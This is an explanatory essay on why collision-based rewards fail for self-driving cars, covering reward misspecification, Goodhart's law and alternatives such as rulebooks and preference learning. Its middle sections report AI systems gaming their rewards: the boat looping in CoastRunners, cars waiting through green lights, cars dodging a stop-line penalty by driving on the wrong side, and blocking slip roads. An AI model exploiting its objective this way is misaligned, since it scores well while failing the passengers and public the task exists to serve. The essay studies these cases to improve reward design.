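Waymo's cars used to have a reputation for being too polite. They hesitated at junctions and waited behind parked vans while traffic built up. In 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that the cars were changing lanes more boldly and setting off sooner. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that November that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in such a busy city.

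A standard formula from traffic engineering shows why hesitation matters. Suppose a car is waiting to join a road where vehicles pass at random, at an average rate of q per second, and it won't go until it finds a gap of T seconds. Its average wait is

wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

With 12 vehicles a minute, q is 0.2, which gives:

| Shortest gap the car will accept | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
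| 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 14 seconds | 63 seconds |

Extra caution quickly adds delay, both for the car and for everyone queueing behind it. If the car needs about five seconds to pull out and get up to speed, a 10-second gap in traffic is already generous, and waiting for a 14-second gap adds 41 seconds for very little extra safety. Accepting a 4-second gap instead of a 6-second one saves less than four seconds and forces an approaching driver to brake. Neither mistake causes a collision as long as that driver is alert.

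Assertive driving may also lead to traffic offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it but had no driver to ticket. One incident doesn't show that the new style leads to more offences, and there is no public count of them from before and after the change.

In the last four months of 2025, Waymo's cars drove past school buses when they should have stopped, and they also waited too long at dark junctions. Making them bolder everywhere would have helped at the junctions but made the school-bus problem worse. A single setting for caution can't fix both problems, because good driving requires patience in some situations and decisiveness in others.

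### Passengers

Benchmarks usually measure comfort by setting limits on acceleration and jerk. In nuPlan, for example, braking counts as comfortable up to about 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car doing 50 km/h stops in 3.4 seconds, over 24 metres. A driver who stopped like that at every red light would get full marks for comfort, though most passengers would prefer braking half as hard.

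A car can also stay within limits on acceleration and still cause motion sickness, which depends on how often a movement repeats as well as how strong it is. People are most sensitive to slow movements that repeat about once every five seconds, so a car that keeps gently speeding up and slowing down at that rate may make its passengers ill. They are more likely to feel sick than a driver because they can't anticipate the next movement.

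Passengers want to feel safe too, and this can depend on more than the driving. In autumn 2024, a woman in San Francisco filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number. The car would not drive at them, so she was stuck until they left. It would have incurred no collision penalty, and it probably shouldn't have driven differently. But a human taxi driver would at least have been there with her, and might have reversed, called for help or shouted at the men.

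In other bad rides, the car simply fails to make progress. In December 2024, Mike Johns, a passenger in Arizona on his way to catch a flight, filmed his Waymo driving in circles around a car park while he asked a company agent on the phone to stop it. He said he was getting dizzy. The car hit nothing and, as far as anyone could tell, obeyed the speed limit.

### The driving test

Driving examiners can fail a candidate who hasn't crashed. Britain's practical test takes about 40 minutes, and very few candidates would have a collision in that time however badly they drove. If the average American driver drives an hour a day, even someone who crashes ten times as often would get through 40 minutes without a police-reported crash more than 99.9 percent of the time.

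The examiner therefore records faults in three grades:

- A *driving fault* is not potentially dangerous, though it may become serious if the candidate keeps repeating it.
- A *serious fault* is potentially dangerous.
- A *dangerous fault* involves actual danger to the candidate, the examiner, the public or property.

Candidates pass if they have no serious or dangerous faults and no more than 15 driving faults. The marking sheet covers signals, mirrors, following distance, the room left when passing others, and responses to signs. It also covers undue hesitation, such as waiting at a junction when it is safe to go, so a candidate can fail for being too timid. The driver who read messages, ran a red light and made a cyclist swerve hit nothing, but each of those faults would be enough to fail this test.

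Unlike a reward function, the driving test doesn't let good marks in one area cancel a dangerous fault in another. It also uses an examiner's judgement of what might have happened, which a collision count lacks. That judgement varies between examiners, and people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. The bigger problem for an automated system is that its abilities may be far more uneven than a human's. A person who handles 40 minutes of traffic well can be expected to respond correctly to a police officer's gestures or a school bus, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a machine.

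### The British legal standard

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel both "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car that hit nobody but repeatedly ran stop signs could therefore fail to qualify.

The Act also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle meets the test. The principles must aim for safer roads overall, as well as cars that meet the careful and competent standard. The government was still consulting on them in June 2026 and plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

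American federal law covers the same faults less directly. NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, so it has to connect bad behaviour to possible harm, which it could not do for a car that was merely rude. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, says that disobeying the law around the buses may increase the risk of crashes and injuries.

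### Do the lives saved outweigh these faults?

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo responded to the school-bus incidents partly by citing its record, which it said showed twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. That is a strong argument if the choice is between these cars and human drivers. School officials in Austin and Atlanta recorded about 30 violations. Even if each carried a 15 percent risk of hitting a child, the upper limit given earlier, the expected number of children hit would be four or five, compared with the 86 pedestrian-injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided.

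*The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars onto the road when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in most of the futures modelled. By that reasoning, banning Waymo over its school-bus violations would put its passengers back into cars driven by people. Human drivers also pass school buses, and in Austin five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo did.

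This is an argument for keeping the cars on the road, but it doesn't excuse their faults. Waymo can avoid pedestrians and also stop for buses. Austin's schools asked Waymo only to stop driving around schools when children were arriving and leaving, which would have removed very few of the miles behind its good record. California's freeway ban was similarly narrow, since the cars could still use ordinary streets.

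The argument also measures the harm on both sides by counting crashes. That works for school buses, where the danger is that a car will hit a child, but not for a delayed ambulance, because nobody has estimated how many patients were harmed by waiting or how many more would be if the fleet were several times larger. Waymo's cars appear to avoid enough serious crashes that the benefit probably still outweighs the harm at present, but nobody can calculate the balance from published figures.

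Most of these omitted qualities affect safety, but a count of the car's own collisions often leaves out the people harmed. Stopping for buses protects children, and staying out of roadworks protects workers. Clear signals prevent crashes between other drivers, and a car that stays still after hitting someone may save that person's life. Timid driving is less serious because it mostly wastes time, though it can tempt the drivers behind into risky overtaking.

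A smooth ride, a quiet night for the neighbours and letting pedestrians take their turn at a crossing have much less to do with injuries. If they matter, they matter because people want them. Even a perfect measure of safety would leave them out.

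## What happens to the omitted qualities when a system is trained hard on the score?

When a reward leaves out the smoothness of the ride, training often makes the ride rougher, because a rougher ride can save a little time and doesn't lower the score. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made the general argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, since the vase has no effect on the reward.

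"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a reward covering one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so a program may cause a lot of disruption for a tiny gain. The paper also says side effects are likely to be bad more often than good, because the status quo may already reflect what people want.

### Braking as late as possible

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stop sign. The reward favours saving time and penalizes collisions and running the sign. (Without the last penalty, the car would do best not to stop at all on an empty road.) If the car brakes at a metres per second squared, it takes 15/a seconds to stop. Cruising over the same distance would take half as long, so stopping costs

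time lost = 15 / (2a)

At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, the car starts braking 56 metres before the line and loses 3.75 seconds. In emergency braking, at 8 metres per second squared, it starts 14 metres before the line and loses 0.94 seconds, which saves about 2.8 seconds. The reward includes no penalty for hard braking, so the car gets the highest reward by making an emergency stop at every stop sign, even if the reward for saving a second is tiny.

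Even a badly chosen comfort penalty would change this. Suppose the reward subtracts one point for each second lost and w × a² for each stop. The total loss is smallest when

a³ = 15 / (4w)

Leaving a quality out of the score can be much worse than giving it the wrong weight. With a weight of w = 0.47, the best braking rate is 2 metres per second squared. If the designer sets w to an eighth of that, the best rate rises only to 4. If w is zero, only the tyres' grip limits the braking rate.

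In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with simple rewards for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The cars learned to avoid crashes with abrupt, last-second manoeuvres. On well over a quarter of their steps, they exceeded limits based on the most aggressive human driving. Most of these violations were in sideways jerk, as the cars flicked their steering from side to side, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit.

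The researchers then trained new cars with the same reward but made movements beyond a limit impossible. They tried one limit at the extremes of human driving and a tighter one based on what seated passengers find comfortable:

| Limit on movements | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
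| Comfortable for passengers | 92.7% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Collisions more than tripled under the looser limit, so the first car's low collision rate depended partly on movements that no human driver would make. Some of these movements were possible only because the simulator let a car go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second, which a real car can't do.

The limited cars also drove almost as roughly as their limits allowed. Under the looser limit, their acceleration or braking exceeded the comfortable range on about 74 percent of steps, as one would expect if the reward doesn't count comfort.

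People don't always put comfort first, though. A car should brake as hard as it can to avoid hitting a child, and the tighter limit would prevent that. Knox and colleagues point out that trading off two things people want can leave them better off if the reward weights both correctly. The car at the stop sign gives up comfort to gain 2.8 seconds, which most passengers would think too little.

### A theorem about incomplete rewards

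Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the argument. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, each measured so that more is better. For driving, these might be speed, comfort and quiet. Their model makes five assumptions:

- People's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute.
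- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's score depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as it can go.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If comfort were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase speed. This would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

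Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest possible value may do little harm if that value is tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the result is bad. For any level of utility u, however low, the robot will end up in a state worse than u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score if and only if the set of possible states with utility of at least u is *compact* for every u. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

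The proof starts with the set of states that are at least as good as u. By compactness, one of these states has the highest score in the set. From that state, the robot can still raise its score by giving up more of an omitted attribute. The highest possible score must therefore lie outside the set, and a robot that gets close enough to it has made people worse off than u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, given some technical assumptions. The more of an attribute people have, the less they gain from spending further resources on it. For example, suppose a designer can divide 100 units of effort between progress p and comfort c, and people's utility is √p + √c:

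| Progress | Comfort | Score (progress only) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Rewarding progress helps at first, because the car starts out far too slow. Utility rises until the halfway point and then falls, while the score keeps rising. In this example comfort can't fall below zero, so utility never falls below 10. The theorem's more dramatic conclusion requires an attribute that can fall much further than comfort can.

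The theorem fails if any of its main assumptions is false. For instance, a score based only on a collision penalty stops rising once the car stops crashing. The car can't then improve its score by giving up comfort, so the penalty alone doesn't push comfort to its minimum. But most driving rewards also include points for progress or a discount factor, and then saving another second always raises the score.

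Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this result. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, any increase in a suitable score is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange because the designer may not know all the omitted attributes. The designer can also revise the score over time. If the score covers the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the robot gives up other attributes only when this improves its score, then small changes make people better off. The designer has to choose new attributes before the changes become large. Waymo similarly changed its software after its cars' honking woke the neighbours, but it learned of the problem only because people complained.

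### Goodhart's law

The table of progress and comfort is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know more usually get better marks, but if the marks matter enough, some students will cheat and raise their marks without learning more. Similarly, people avoid crashes partly by driving carefully, but a program trained to avoid them may find other ways, such as swerving at the last moment. Its clean record is then weaker evidence that the rest of its driving is good.

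### Faster traffic and longer journeys

In Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the question was whether more capable programs do more harm when the reward is wrong. One of their tests used a simulated motorway with a slip road. A program controlled a few of the cars, and the rest followed a standard model of human driving. The true objective was to keep journeys short and acceleration gentle. The researchers trained programs on four imperfect versions of it, and varied the size of the neural network:

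| Reward used in training | Did larger networks do worse on the true objective? |
|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes |
| Average speed instead of journey time | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |

When the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge, because this gave a higher average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges at 25 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 28, the average speed is (20 × 28 + 25)/21 = 27.9. If it stops, the average is (20 × 30 + 0)/21 = 28.6, even though its passenger never arrives.

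In all three of the harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. A designer who tests a small network, finds that it merges politely and then trains a larger one may therefore get no warning of the drop. Letting a program control acceleration more precisely also lowered its true reward in the traffic simulation, while its score stayed about the same.

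The traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used to test their definition of a proxy was of the same kind. Training on average speed broke its correlation with short journeys. Here the true reward is the total journey time with a minus sign, in thousands:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

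Training on average speed made the total journey time about 25 times as long as under human driving, again because the cars blocked the slip road. The designer would have got a better result by keeping the human model unchanged.

Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as a policy trained on a proxy doing worse on the true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than an earlier one by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Under the earlier definition, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it is equivalent to the true reward apart from its scale, and no practical driving reward would meet that standard. The newer definition is more useful, but it excludes some bad driving. A car that brakes uncomfortably hard at every stop sign but crashes much less than people do may still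 be better than human driving overall, and then its braking doesn't count as reward hacking.

### Loopholes at traffic lights

Other researchers use "reward hacking" more broadly, for any method of getting a high score that the designer didn't want. The standard example is a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 such surprises. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

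Without the lagoon, the same reward would probably have produced a boat that raced. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers have to examine a reward together with the environment where the program will earn it. Two cases from driving simulators show the same thing.

The first example comes from Roach, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues compared with their own. Its reward included points at every step for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Traffic lights in CARLA have long red phases and short green ones, so some cars learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the right speed earns a point per second. A car that never moves collects 30 of the 35 possible points in each cycle without steering or avoiding anyone.

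Many training runs eventually got past this stage. But even after training, the cars slowed as they approached green lights, presumably so they could wait at the next red. Jaeger and colleagues instead rewarded route completion, which removes this incentive because a car gets no reward for waiting.

The second loophole appeared in the Tartu study, where Sisask and colleagues penalized cars for crossing a stop line on red. On their map, the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty.

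The reward only weakly discouraged driving on the wrong side. At the weights used in testing, the published formula takes off about 0.25 points for each second of driving directly against the lane. Although the designers penalized both offences, a car could therefore lose fewer points by making a detour of less than four seconds on the wrong side than by crossing the line, which carried a one-point penalty.

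This loophole accounted for 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA, unlike the training reward, counts it as a violation if a car has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red, so they weren't reward hacking. GIGAFLOW's cars committed very few violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that GIGAFLOW handled traffic lights in nearly the same way, so a program won't necessarily learn to use a loophole in its reward.

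Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they surveyed. They suggest that designers who adjust a reward by trial and error would notice and fix them. Milder loopholes are easier to miss. One of the surveyed rewards encouraged a car in a racing game to stay in the middle of the track, so it never learned the fastest line through a bend. Knox and colleagues propose finding such cases by taking a drive with some odd behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the total rewards of the two drives. If the drive with the odd behaviour scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

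### Limits of the argument

On a real road, physics limits how much a car can sacrifice other qualities for speed. In early versions of the Tartu simulator, cars took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds. Sisask and colleagues then limited tyre grip, so that a car entering a bend too fast ran wide. They also varied the grip without giving the policy that information, which favours leaving some margin. But a passenger becomes uncomfortable long before the tyres slide, so physics prevents only the most extreme driving.

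A car that stops violently at every sign will sometimes be hit from behind, so if the simulator includes these crashes, the collision penalty also discourages some hard braking. In self-play, though, the cars behind may react so quickly that they rarely hit it, and the penalty then does little to keep the ride comfortable.

Some omitted qualities improve along with the score. In four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues tested, including the one where the penalty for acceleration was too small, larger networks did not lower the true reward. Another of the four used Riverraid, a video game in which the player flies a plane along a river. The training reward favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. The same could happen in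 driving, where a car that looks further ahead may crash less and brake more gently. But some Riverraid programs found a bug that held the plane still at the start, where it could survive without shooting, much as a parked car can avoid a collision penalty.

Karwowski and colleagues tried to measure how common the problem is. They generated many small artificial tasks, gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, and trained on the proxies with increasing intensity. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as training intensified. In the rest it didn't fall, so harder training on an imperfect reward often does no damage. The tasks were tiny and the rewards random, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in driving. But the experiments support stopping early, and Karwowski and colleagues derived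 a rule for when to stop. The rule provably avoids the fall if the designer can put an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward.

A designer can also keep training close to human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy in average reward per step. σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and r is the correlation between them. χ² measures how much the frequencies of situations and actions differ between the new policy and the base policy, and it is zero if they are the same. The true reward is certain to improve if the part in square brackets is positive.

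Suppose the proxy improves by one standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee holds while χ² is below 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. Now suppose that human drivers spend 0.1 percent of their time stopped on slip roads and the new policy spends 10 percent. That change alone raises χ² to about 9.8, which is too high for the guarantee to hold even with a correlation of 0.9. Such a policy may still be good, but the correlation no longer gives any assurance that it is.

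In the traffic simulation, adding a penalty based on χ² brought the true reward to −1.15, about twice as good as the human model and close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward. A simpler penalty on differences in actions, similar to the one Cornelisse and colleagues used with half an hour of human driving, reached −1.33. Both results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

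Mild training also has a drawback, because these cars become safe through hard training. Stopping GIGAFLOW's training after 100 million steps, for instance, would have left its cars crashing into each other. Staying close to human driving has a similar drawback if the aim is to crash much less often than people do. A designer who needs a very low crash rate will probably have to train hard, which makes it more important to include the other qualities in the reward.

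## What has been tried in place of a simple accident penalty?

The most direct way to include another quality in a reward is to add a term for it. Most driving rewards are already *weighted sums* of this kind:

G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x measures one thing about the drive, such as the number of collisions or the minutes taken, and each weight w sets how many points a unit is worth. Other terms of this kind penalize near misses and departures from recorded human driving. A weighted sum can cover anything the designer thinks of and can measure, but the designer also has to choose the weights.

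### Choosing the weights

No single penalty for crossing a solid line suits both a stopped van and a slow lorry. Suppose the reward deducts 5 points for crossing the line and 0.1 for each second of delay. A car behind a van stopped in a narrow street does best to cross if the van will stay for more than 50 seconds, and few people would object. But the same weights also make it worthwhile to cross the line to overtake a slow lorry whenever that saves a minute. A penalty of 50 points would prevent the overtaking, but it would also leave the car waiting behind a van that stopped for eight minutes.

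*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found that published reward functions generally could not relax a rule when the situation required it, or enforce several traffic laws at once. None made the speed limit strict. They based the speeding penalty on how far the car exceeded the limit, so a car could still increase its total reward by speeding if it gained enough elsewhere.

Measuring the attributes is also harder than it looks. Knox and colleagues tried to define three of them and had trouble with each:

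- Progress could be the share of the route completed. But then a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, and most passengers would much prefer the second.
- The penalties for breaking the law come as fines, hours spent in court and sometimes time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. They also leave out the cost to police and courts.
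- Passengers could rate their rides, but surveys are biased and a nuisance. Whether people book again may be better evidence.

A sum may also be the wrong way to combine attributes. If success means arriving without a collision, a car shouldn't get partial credit for arriving after a collision or for avoiding one but never arriving.

Designers can put off choosing the weights by training for many combinations at once, much as GIGAFLOW did with its random weights. This makes the car easy to adjust later, for instance when fuel prices change, but somebody still has to choose the weights before the car goes on the road.

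### Pricing everything in money

To avoid arbitrary weights, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in the same unit, money. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone the drive affects. Prices for outcomes such as injuries would be based on what people would pay to avoid them.

Governments already put a price on the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million for 2020.

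Suppose a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour, and overtaking would save 30 seconds, or 15 cents. Overtaking is then worthwhile only if the added chance of killing someone is below

0.15 / 11,600,000 = 1 in 77 million

Americans run about that much risk in one ordinary mile of driving. Including prices for injuries and damage would make the limit stricter. The limit comes from figures that other people can check and dispute, unlike a penalty that someone adjusted until the car learned well.

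But the same prices can also give very dangerous driving a favorable score. If each mile driven is worth a dollar after costs, and deaths are the only harm with a price, driving breaks even with staying parked at one death per 11.6 million miles. Americans drive about 84 million miles per death, so a car seven times as deadly would still score higher than a parked one. Pricing injuries would narrow the gap, but the bigger problem is that the calculation compares driving with staying at home, whereas the public compares a self-driving car with other drivers.

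Pricing also leaves out anything that nobody has put a price on, which probably includes a pedestrian's turn at a crossing. What people would pay depends on their wealth, so a designer who used individual prices would give more weight to a rich passenger's hurry than to a poor neighbour's sleep. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained on a reward like this.

### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues replaced weights with an order of priority. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, and used the method on its cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules, some ranked above others. Each rule scores how badly a drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.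 A car may therefore break a lower rule only to do better on a higher one.

With the stopped van as the obstacle, one of their examples has four options and three main rules. A 1 means that the option breaks the rule:

| Option | Don't stay blocked | Don't cross the line | Don't get too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
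| Cross the line and swing out wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting is the worst option because the rule against staying blocked ranks highest. If staying inside the line ranks above keeping a gap, the car squeezes past. If the order is reversed, it crosses the line, and a fourth rule at the bottom, which favours short paths, rules out the wide swing. Censi and colleagues tried both orders in their research car's planning software, which produced the two different paths. If neither rule ranks above the other, the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against crossing the line, and the manufacturer can choose.

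A rule against collisions ranks above all of these, so the car can't cross into oncoming traffic to get round the van. It also won't cross the solid line to overtake the slow lorry, as long as the rule against crossing the line ranks above saving time.

Censi and colleagues recommend measuring violations of each rule in a way that still distinguishes better from worse once the car has broken it, such as by the time spent above a speed limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least slow down. People make similar distinctions about solid lines. *DriveJudge* (2026) includes annotated examples in which edging across a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck counts as reasonable, but staying in the opposite lane too long does not.

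Ranking the rules prevents comfort or courtesy from offsetting a crash, but it also means that the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the top rule counted every slight risk of hitting someone, the best plan would be to stay parked, as with a collision penalty alone. The designer can avoid this by counting only the collisions that the car predicts, or only risks above some threshold, but choosing that threshold is as hard as choosing a weight.

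The order can be contentious. In another test, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when its planner received a false signal that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, because this left more room to brake and made the impact slower. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above other collisions, the path stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. That order protects the company from liability but makes the crash harder. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should settle such questions after public discussion.

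Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A rulebook, like a weighted sum, leaves out anything nobody has written into it.

Rulebooks can also guide training. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) made a rulebook part of the reward for simulated cars under German law, which generally forbids crossing a solid line. The cars had to follow every rule by default, but later in training they faced situations where they could proceed only by making an exception.

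### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

A designer can infer the reward from what people do or say instead of writing it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Abbeel and Ng applied to driving styles, finds a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. It can pick up preferences that drivers have never put into words, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. But it also picks up their bad habits, and in the traditional version the designer still decides which features the reward can depend on.

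Pairwise comparisons don't require anyone to drive well. People watch two drives and say which is better, and a program looks for a reward that predicts their answers. The usual model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B))))

If the two drives have the same return, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A's return is 2 points higher, it predicts that 88 percent will choose A. The careful driver and the one who read messages both arrived undamaged, so comparing them would give the program information that a collision count leaves out.

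Yang and colleagues point out that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change looks natural or a car yields at the right moment, and learned rewards can help with this. Many recent systems skip the reward and train the policy directly on comparisons between drives, making the preferred drives more probable. The comparisons may come from people, from moments when an expert had to take over, or from a *vision-language model*, a program trained on both images and text.

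The choice of pairs matters because annotators for *DriveJudge* often saw two plans that were equally good, such as one in which the car crept forward and one in which it stayed still. Forcing them to pick a winner would have added noise, and a program trained on their answers might have learned a preference that nobody held.

### Inverse reward design

A reward can also fit all the evidence and still be wrong. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that several rewards may produce ideal behaviour in the situations used for training when only some of them work elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should allow for this by treating the written reward as evidence about the true objective, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations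 they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer tests a car only on roads without school buses and writes a reward that doesn't mention them. The true penalty for passing a stopped bus might be 0, 10 or 100 points. All three would have produced the same driving on those roads, so the written reward is no evidence for one over another. When the car later meets a stopped bus, it would gain 1 point for saving time by passing. A car that took the reward literally would pass, but one that guarded against the worst case would wait, because passing could score 1 − 100 = −99 points and waiting would score 0.

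Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small grids where a robot had to reach a target. The designer had considered dirt and grass but not lava. The robot that allowed for uncertainty about the true reward entered the lava much less often than the one that took the stated reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, as a car might mistake a school bus for an ordinary bus, and this misled the literal robot. The sorting also made it harder for the other robot to work out which true rewards were possible.

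The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even things that are harmless or good, so a car might refuse to drive under street decorations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the key to solving this will be asking the designer follow-up questions. On the road, such questions could pile up as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, ask the questions during development instead. Their program looks for the simulated situation that would reveal most about the true reward, which is often one where the current reward fails. The designer then revises the reward and repeats the process. In a simple task where a car had to merge past other vehicles and obstacles, this improved a reward with six weighted features faster than the methods they compared it with. But the program can only propose situations that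 its simulator contains, so it would not have suggested a school bus unless someone had added one.

### The rater feedback score

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's benchmark for *end-to-end* driving systems, which plan a path directly from camera images, uses human ratings instead of a collision count. Its 4,021 recordings show situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of driving, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. NAVSIM's score is hard to apply to these situations because it requires knowing where every road user will go, which is difficult with birds, and because it heavily penalizes leaving the road even when that is the safest choice.

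In each rated scene, trained raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. They then choose three possible five-second paths, including at least one good one, and score them. A path starts with 10 points and loses

- 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time
- 1 point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency.

Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. The basic deduction for a collision is no larger than those for needless braking and hesitation combined, so the scores depend heavily on how raters use this discretion.

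The *rater feedback score* compares a system's planned path with the three rated ones, three and five seconds ahead. For each rated path, it calculates

score = s × 0.1^(m − 1) if m is above 1, and s otherwise

where s is the raters' score for that path. The number m is the distance between the planned and rated positions divided by an allowed margin, calculated separately for the sideways and lengthwise distances, and the larger result counts. At 11 metres per second or more, the margins are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At walking pace they are half as large. The system gets the highest of its three scores at each moment, the two moments are averaged, and any result below 4 becomes 4.

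For example, suppose a plan follows a path worth 10 points but is 1.5 metres to one side of it after three seconds and within the margin after five. It gets 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 points at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 6.6.

This method can give credit for braking late, changing lanes or partly leaving the road if raters approved of it. Its scores correlate only mildly with displacement error, and some systems score poorly even though their paths stay close, on average, to the human driver's. But a good plan that resembles none of the three rated paths gets 4 points, the same as a terrible one. The car also never carries out its plan, so other road users never react to it.

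### Two loopholes in the score

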